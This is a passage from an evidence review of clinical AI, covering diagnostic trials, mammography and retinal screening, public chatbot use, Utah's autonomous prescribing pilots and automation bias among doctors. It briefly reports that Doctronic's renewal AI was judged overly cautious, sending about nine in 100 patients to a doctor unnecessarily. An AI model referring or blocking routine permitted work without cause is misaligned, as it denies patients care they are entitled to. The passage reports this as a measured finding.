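Omissions like this made up more than 80% of the severe errors when Wu and colleagues tested 20 well-known LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. The clinical tools did best as a group. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any system tested.

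These percentages don't predict how often patients would be injured. The grading software often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But the test's questions are closer than most to those doctors actually ask, including in what they leave out about the patient.

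### What the physicians left out

In April 2026 the same researchers gave the cases to 101 fully qualified generalists from across the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two using only conventional resources, two using those resources plus a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two using anything they liked, including AI products of their choice. In a crossover trial like this, the researchers compare each physician's results across the conditions, so differences in ability between physicians matter less. The physicians' plans were scored the same way as the LLMs' plans.

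The physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below the leading LLMs working alone. Some hardly used the AI. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. Plans written with AI scored well above those written without it, but this gap may overstate the benefit because stronger physicians may have been more willing to use AI, or physicians may have used it on easier cases.

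A bigger problem, seen in the chat transcripts, was that physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. The researchers calculated that if every physician had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to her own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice alone.

The researchers made those plans themselves, though, by merging two texts after the trial, and then scored the result. This is a good way to test whether physicians and GPT-5.4 miss different things, and they evidently do. But merging two lists never removes a correct action, so it can't lower recall, which is a large advantage on a test where most severe errors are omissions. Bad recommendations from GPT-5.4 would lower precision, but not by enough to cancel the gain. A physician in a clinic would have to read all that advice, decide what to reject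 and persuade the patient to follow the rest. The experts rated only medical harm, so the expense of extra tests and appointments doesn't count against the longer plan.

The baseline for the combined plans was also fairly weak. The researchers compared them with the advice GPT-5.4 gave in these chats, most of which were very short. General-purpose LLMs did better on the test when instructed to give a complete plan, so GPT-5.4 working alone with good instructions would probably have been harder to beat.

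Another LLM could also supply the missing items. Wu and colleagues had LLMs review plans, and the results were 2.6 percentage points better when a model reviewed another model's plan instead of its own. Having a strong final reviewer made an even bigger difference.

### What the reviews add

Combining the trials statistically hasn't produced a firmer answer. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published up to June 2025 and found only ten that met their criteria, of which just two had comparable accuracy figures. People with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as people without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the LLM could have made them much less accurate or much more accurate.

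Two studies that used broader scores, like those of Goh and colleagues, showed an average gain of 4.9 points. The gain was statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues predicted that the effect in a new study in a different setting could be anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested the LLM alone, adding a person did not always improve the results.

An older and larger body of work is less favourable to teams of physicians and AI. The *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and colleagues cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), that review concluded that such teams did no better than medical AI alone.

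### Microsoft's simulated patients

In most of these trials, the physician and the AI receive all the facts at once. Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with a short description of the patient and has to request the rest by asking questions or ordering tests, which a second program answers from the case file. Several AI agents act as members of a medical team, proposing diagnoses and debating which tests are worth their price. Microsoft published the results in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced them as a step towards what the company calls medical superintelligence.

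Microsoft's diagnostic AI, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical cases from an emergency department, the rates were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials, which addresses a fair criticism of an earlier test of the system, where physicians had no access to books, colleagues or the internet.

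The physicians still worked individually. Hospitals normally send cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, and the study included neither, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. The reported comparison is also with physicians who didn't use the system, so it doesn't show how the two would do together. The room for improvement looks small. By the accuracy formula, if physicians alone were right in 5% of the emergency cases, even a physician who resisted all wrong advice would have to accept 87% of right advice to beat the system.

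The arguing agents account for little of the lead. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 78.9% of the journal cases right with a short, basic prompt. The full system added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of testing from $8,400 to about $5,400 per case. On the emergency cases, it did not significantly improve on the LLM alone.

The emergency cases are also less typical than they sound. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that all the patients were later admitted to hospital, and that the selection favoured cases with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases in the collection, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so some answers marked wrong in the study may have been right. If MAI-DxO requests information that the file doesn't contain, the program simulating the patient may generate a finding that nobody observed.

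### From written cases to working clinics

In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used the medical records of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the AI diagnosed the patients better than physicians did. In one case, a patient came in with a blood clot in the lung, improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug wasn't working. Based on the records, the AI correctly suggested a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

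This weakens the objection that LLMs do well only on cases somebody has tidied up for them, although clinicians had still examined the patients and written the records.

The best-known evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, deliver much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda had already tried reminders based on fixed rules, but these couldn't handle the variety of patients. It then gave its clinicians an LLM called AI Consult. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an early version, in which the clinician pressed a button and chose one of several kinds of feedback on the patient's record. Penda later redesigned the tool to give feedback automatically at important moments, without so many alerts that clinicians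 would start to ignore them.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied the redesigned tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the study. The reviewers had to judge care from the notes, so the tool could have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes.

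Even so, this result supplies the evidence that studies of written cases most lacked. It suggests that AI still helps clinicians when they face real patients, queues and incomplete information. The redesign also addresses a problem in Wu and colleagues' trial, where physicians rarely asked for the good advice available to them. A specialist in an American hospital would probably gain less than a clinical officer with nobody to consult.

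The Penda study can't show whether clinicians improved on the AI, because it compared AI help with no AI help and included no patients whom the AI managed alone. A later trial in Kenyan primary care, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, has the same limitation. It randomly assigned groups instead of individual patients, which helps because a clinician who learns something from the AI with one patient will remember it with the next.

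According to Medical Economics, rules on liability, licensing and payment make it hard to test AI alone in a live clinic. But researchers can record what an AI would have done without letting it act. Microsoft and Beth Israel plan to do this with patients who agree to talk to MAI-DxO alongside their ordinary treatment, and will compare its recommendations with the decisions of the patients' doctors.

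## What happens when AI treats or screens patients with less checking by professionals?

Less checking has worked well in screening, where the software answers one narrow question and doctors follow up whatever it flags. It has worked badly when people describe a medical problem to a general chatbot and decide for themselves what to do. Utah is now testing AI that prescribes, but the results so far measure how often doctors agree with it, not how patients fare.

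### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) because a single reader misses more cancers. Most of this effort goes into normal images, since radiologists find cancer in only about five of every 1,000 women screened. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

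Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. This assignment of second readers was the only decision the software made on its own. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious spots on higher-risk images. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and only radiologists could call a woman back for more tests.

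Hernström and colleagues published the results on detection and workload in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported the cancers found between screenings in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
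| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. But finding more cancers doesn't always help, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure of whether AI helps, because many of these are tumours that grow fast or that the radiologists missed. If the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous, fewer should appear before the next screening.

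The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. This is good evidence that a programme like Sweden's can drop nearly half its readings without missing many more cancers. The trial has not shown that fewer women die of breast cancer.

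MASAI had no AI-alone group, so its results don't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary. The trial also removed a reader from most mammograms and, at the same time, gave the remaining readers the software's scores and marks. The scores and marks probably explain the extra cancers detected, since removing a reader is very unlikely to have helped.

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomized. In 2025, Eisemann and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, about 261,000 of them with AI. Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The software labelled some mammograms as clearly normal, and it raised an alert if a radiologist was about to clear one that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back about the same share of women in both groups.

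The radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed from the start. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists read the images and how suspicious the software found them, but adjustment cannot replace random assignment. PRAIM is more useful for showing what happened when the radiologists and the software disagreed. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the radiologist might otherwise have missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in images that the software had labelled normal, which a programme would have missed if people had stopped looking at those images. In terms of the formula for team accuracy, the radiologists gained far more by accepting right advice than by resisting wrong advice.

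### Retinal screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Treatment can prevent blindness, but people often notice nothing until the damage is advanced. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, though many patients don't go to them.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes. If the photographs are good enough, the software either detects more than mild disease and recommends seeing an eye specialist, or recommends another test in 12 months. Nobody reviews the result before the patient gets it. For patients whose result is negative, the screening is fully automated. The FDA has since authorized competing systems.

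Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 240 have more than mild disease, about the same share as in the trial. The software would refer 209 of the 240 and miss 31. It would also refer about 71 of the other 760. Specialists would see 280 people instead of 1,000, and about 4% of the 720 told to come back in a year would have disease that the software missed.

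Specialists miss disease too. In 2023, Lim and colleagues compared another authorized system, EyeArt, with ophthalmologists who examined the same patients' eyes directly. EyeArt detected 96% of eyes with more than mild disease, while the ophthalmologists detected 28%. The ophthalmologists almost never raised a false alarm, but EyeArt flagged about 12% of healthy eyes. The study judged both against experts' grading of photographs, which favours EyeArt because it also works from photographs. Even so, the result suggests that sending every patient to a specialist would not catch every case.

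The task suits automation because it involves checking for only one disease, and a camera captures nearly everything needed to do that. Because the task never changes, researchers can measure the error rate before a clinic relies on the software. Mistakes also do fairly little harm. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, and because the disease usually develops slowly, next year's test may catch a case that this year's missed. A specialist examines everyone the software refers before any treatment starts. However, an all-clear covers only this disease, and a specialist looking into the same eye might have noticed a tumour or early glaucoma.

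The strongest argument for the software is that more people get tested. In a 2024 trial published in *Nature Communications*, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test during their diabetes appointment or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone offered the AI test had been screened, compared with 22% of those referred. If most referred patients never go, software that misses one case in eight will still find much more disease than referral to a specialist who misses none.

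### The public alone with a chatbot

No professional is involved when someone asks a chatbot about a sudden headache. The chatbot can only give advice, and a person without medical training decides what to do with it.

Bean and colleagues tested whether LLMs help people assess medical problems without a professional, in a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave about 1,300 British adults short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine having it at home. Participants said which conditions might explain the problem and what they should do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

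When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. The control group chose the right action about as often and did better at naming a condition, so the LLMs gave these people no measurable help. The roughly 34% accuracy is that of the people using the chatbots, though the Washington Post's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* attributes it to the chatbots themselves.

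The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they were given the full description. Many participants had left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, more than half began with only part of the information, and the models often didn't ask for the rest. The drop was even larger between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models typically mentioned several conditions, some right and some wrong, and participants often failed to pick out the right one. About half of the people who had been told a relevant condition didn't include one in their final answer.

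A doctor normally draws out the details that matter and tells the patient which possibility to take seriously. Most studies of written cases leave out both steps.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a higher score on written cases wouldn't show that, since these models already scored 95% on them. The participants were also pretending to be ill. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to read the reply carefully.

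### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's programmes are designed to avoid both problems. The software asks a set of questions, checks the answers against records and then issues a prescription, so the patient doesn't have to know what to mention or choose among several suggestions. But unlike a chatbot, the software can give patients access to a drug.

The first programme, announced in January 2026, renews existing prescriptions through a chatbot made by the American company Doctronic. According to the news agency AP, patients confirm their identity and then answer questions about their prescriptions and medical history, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send the order to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

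The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the list excludes injections, pain management drugs and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and each renewal costs $4. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one or change a dose. Patients must also see a clinician at regular intervals, in person or by video.

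The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes how the agreement reduces checking in three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews the AI's renewal soon after it takes effect. In phase three, clinicians check only a random sample. By the definitions used here, phase one has a human in the loop and the later phases are full automation with an audit.

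### Have the renewals become automatic?

Many reports say that an AI renews prescriptions without a physician checking each one. Becker's Hospital Review wrote in January that it does so "without physician involvement", and Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* said in April that no physician has to review the decision. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, which summarises a paper by Gerke, Cohen and Parikh in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that a physician oversees the first 250 renewals, after which the AI works without human oversight of individual renewals.

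These accounts describe what the agreement would eventually allow. In April, the state said physicians were reviewing every renewal. AP reported the same in July, adding that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months into the programme, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also placed it in phase one.

By late October, the state had slowed the first step towards automation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally advance after 250 renewals in total. It now needs 250 within each group of medications, and only that group advances. The office must still approve the move, and it named no group that had advanced. As of early December 2026, a doctor therefore probably still approves every Doctronic renewal. It is less certain whether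 the pilot will continue, because its first term ran only to October 2026 and any extension required a new decision by the office.

Checking 250 renewals is also a weak test for rare harms. Even if doctors found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, a programme that renewed 10,000 prescriptions would issue about 120 dangerous ones. Doctors would have to check about 3,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000.

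### What the first five months showed

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the rest. They considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

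Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six renewals that the reviewing doctor wasn't ready to approve and sent about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily. Those extra referrals are reasonable caution in a new system, but they limit how much work the AI saves doctors. Even if the AI issued every renewal it recommended without review, doctors would still handle more than a quarter of the requests.

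A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This method favors the AI. Because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician approved, the second review could raise the AI's score but never lower it, even if the first physician had approved something too readily.

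The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about black stools, a sign of bleeding in the stomach, the physician wouldn't know there was anything to worry about. High agreement therefore shows that the AI draws sensible conclusions from its interviews, but it is much weaker evidence that the interviews are good enough. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's presentation to the licensing board.

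There is even less evidence on harm and benefit. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the supervising clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. These results don't show how safe the AI would be without the physicians, because they were there to stop its mistakes. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, since it had left most of those measurements to later phases.

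Doctronic had little evidence on renewals before the launch. The company told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In a paper by company scientists, the AI's diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations, according to AP. Neither figure measures decisions to renew a drug the patient already takes. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first.

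### The dispute over safety and access

In April, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued in a letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) that every renewal is a medical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. A patient who keeps getting refills without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

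The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave AP the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

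The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the programme, mainly because a physician was reviewing every renewal, but also because the AI has to screen for side effects and interactions each time. Physician review is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it can't justify the later phases, which remove the physician. The state has since set up a working group with the board and taken two drugs off the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines.

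Supporters of the programme point to patients who stop taking drugs they need. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that this causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. Gerke and colleagues reply that people also stop because of side effects or because they don't understand the treatment, and that automatic renewal solves neither problem. They accept that it may still help some patients.

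Utah also expects to have fewer people to do this work. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said up to 40% of those who now deliver care will have retired by 2035. A chatbot is available at night, and people have told the state that they value its use of several languages.

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen to patients without the AI. The board is comparing the chatbot with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal, and such a doctor could well be safer. Doctronic is thinking of patients who can't get an appointment and run out of blood pressure tablets, for whom a slightly worse check may be much better than none. Settling the matter would require comparing the health of patients who use the AI with that of similar patients who renew their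 prescriptions in the usual way, but the published results compare the AI only with its reviewers.

The AI may also change after the tests. Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since reviewers found it overly cautious. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes. Both changes could help patients, but agreement rates from a cautious system with a short list of drugs wouldn't measure how well a less cautious system with a longer list performs. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about this kind of "scope creep", according to TechTarget. Vendors may be able to make large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

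### AI that examines and prescribes

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system choose treatments for patients no doctor had seen. The system, an app from Nolla Health, treats mild to moderate acne in adults. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the app scores the severity of the acne from photographs of the face taken at five angles, then picks a treatment from a restricted list. The list has eight drugs, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app must refuse or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has severe acne.

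Renewing a drug starts from a doctor's earlier judgment, but here the AI makes the diagnosis itself. If it mistakes another skin disease for acne, there is no earlier examination to correct the error. But the drugs are much safer than a blood thinner. According to HealthDay, the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

At first, two physicians must approve each of the AI's prescriptions before it goes out. HealthDay reports that this phase covers the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them every week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month. To move to the next phase, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the reviewing physicians, and the AI must not have missed any case that the rules required it to stop. Patients can message a physician at any time.

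Doctronic's AI, with 91% agreement on first review, would not have met Nolla's standard, although the two tasks differ. The licensing board was also involved earlier this time. Nolla met with it before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The American Medical Association still objects. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said an AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as people, and doubted that it could.

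Nolla argues that its app reduces costs and waiting for patients. The app costs about $5 a month, plus the price of the medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. According to the company's figures in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, and 11 counties have no dermatologist. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says dermatologists would have more time for melanoma if they saw fewer routine acne cases.

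Fadul also said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Those tests may show that the system can grade acne from a photograph, but not whether patients' skin clears up or how many of them have something else. Nolla has to send the state monthly reports that include any outcomes it observes, and it checks in with patients every week, so it could collect this information. But the conditions for reducing oversight are about whether the AI agrees with physicians, so it could meet them without anyone knowing whether the treatment worked.

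Utah approved two other companies at the same time. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much like Doctronic, and Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic-floor exercises, which physical therapists will review at first. Both need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

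## Why do clinicians accept wrong AI advice and ignore right advice?

Doctors can accept an AI's wrong recommendations or reject its right ones. To make fewer of both mistakes, they have to recognise which recommendations are wrong, and experiments suggest they are often poor at this.

### Following wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

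Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups used ChatGPT, although they didn't have to.

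The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points don't measure how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. Some physicians who received wrong advice would have missed the diagnosis anyway, and only lacked the help that the other group received. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

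Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that any wrong information misleads doctors, so the effect may not be specific to AI. An older experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports them. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. If the reply is right, teaching doctors about the quirks of LLMs won't solve the problem, because it lies in how people handle suggestions generally. Wrong AI advice would still endanger patients, and it could mislead more doctors than a mistaken colleague would, because a hospital may give them all the same software.

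Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions, so these numbers don't show how often real software misleads radiologists.

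People also check less when checking is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. A busy doctor has little effort to spare, and an LLM's fluent answer gives her few hints that something is wrong. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said of AI answers, "I would never simply adopt it", but three others admitted that an answer had nearly swayed them too much.

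Doctors may copy AI less in real clinics than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers checked whether doctors had adopted the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. They could not tell the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial doesn't show how doctors would have handled a wrong assessment.

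### When citations replace checking

Developers of medical chatbots often display sources so that doctors can check the answers. The skin-disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that this can backfire, even though the LLM made physicians more accurate overall. After seeing the LLM's answer, the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported it, then made their final choice.

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
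|---|---|---|
| Switched to the LLM's right answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Kept own right answer against the LLM's wrong one | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The physicians had good reason to be impressed by the citations. The LLM was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation, and on 66% of the others. When physicians saw support, they corrected 93 of their own mistakes and changed only 15 right answers to the LLM's wrong ones.

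A passage that an AI cites can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the AI's answer is correct. Checking that the passage matches the answer is easier than working out whether the answer fits the patient, and a doctor who has done only the first may feel that she has done both. A citation that doesn't support the answer could therefore make a mistake harder to catch than no citation at all.

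This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 48 responses tested resistance to wrong advice, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the citations after reading the LLM's answer, so some may have called a citation supportive because the answer had convinced them. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant, contradicting and missing citations.

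### Ignoring right advice

The classic evidence that clinicians ignore right advice comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reported that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's estimate of each disease's probability. The researchers scored everyone against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The August 2026 revision adds that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them had something to gain from it.

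The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough. They also treated its predictions as separate evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose the chance of a disease is 50% before anyone sees the image, and one shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put it at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI's prediction adds no new information, so she should stay at 75%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3, which takes them to 9 to 1, or 90%. Even if she gives the prediction only half its weight, multiplying by √3 instead of 3, she ends up at 84%.

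A radiologist can trust the AI too little and still do worse for having seen its prediction. In the researchers' model, the harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, while giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice but does no harm by itself. The predictions helped radiologists when the AI was very confident but made them perform worse when it was uncertain.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in a new experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation. Doctors may also be slow to recognise how good the best LLMs are. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 37 physicians gave higher ratings to LLMs that did better on standard medical tests, but each further improvement in test scores raised the ratings by less. Another possible reason for this diminishing effect is that the tests reward things physicians don't value.

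How often clinicians reject AI advice can change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists at a large academic health system. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots flagged by an AI tool in their first year with it, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. The data don't show which, because for most patients they record only whether the radiologist and the AI agreed, not which was right. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring but would not reveal a modest change in accuracy.

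### Which readers gain?

Even after years of use, some radiologists in that study rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all of them. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) looked again at the 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays. When Martin considered accuracy and confidence together, the readers who were less accurate on their own gained more from AI, as expected, since they had more mistakes to correct. Among equally accurate readers, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. A likely reason is that they could better judge when they needed help. Overconfidence leads readers to reject good advice, and underconfidence leads them to accept bad advice.

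These differences are small. By Martin's measure, average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and a reader whose confidence matched their accuracy better by one standard deviation gained about half a percentage point more. The link with confidence was not statistically significant when Martin measured it in two other ways. It is also only a correlation, so training radiologists to judge their own accuracy might not make the AI more useful to them.

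AI predictions can also help a radiologist on one case and hurt the same radiologist on the next. Agarwal and colleagues found that the predictions helped radiologists when they were unsure of a diagnosis and harmed them when they were confident. A hospital could therefore do better by choosing when to show the predictions than by choosing which doctors see them.

The type of AI system also matters. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted a wrong output from a conventional reasoning model 67 times and distrusted a right one 37 times. With an agentic system, which carries out several steps by itself, the counts were 49 and 5. However, the study counted an output as trusted when a physician ranked it first out of three, which is a much weaker commitment than treating a patient based on it.

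### Do doctors lose the skill they need as supervisors?

Regular work with AI may also erode doctors' own ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

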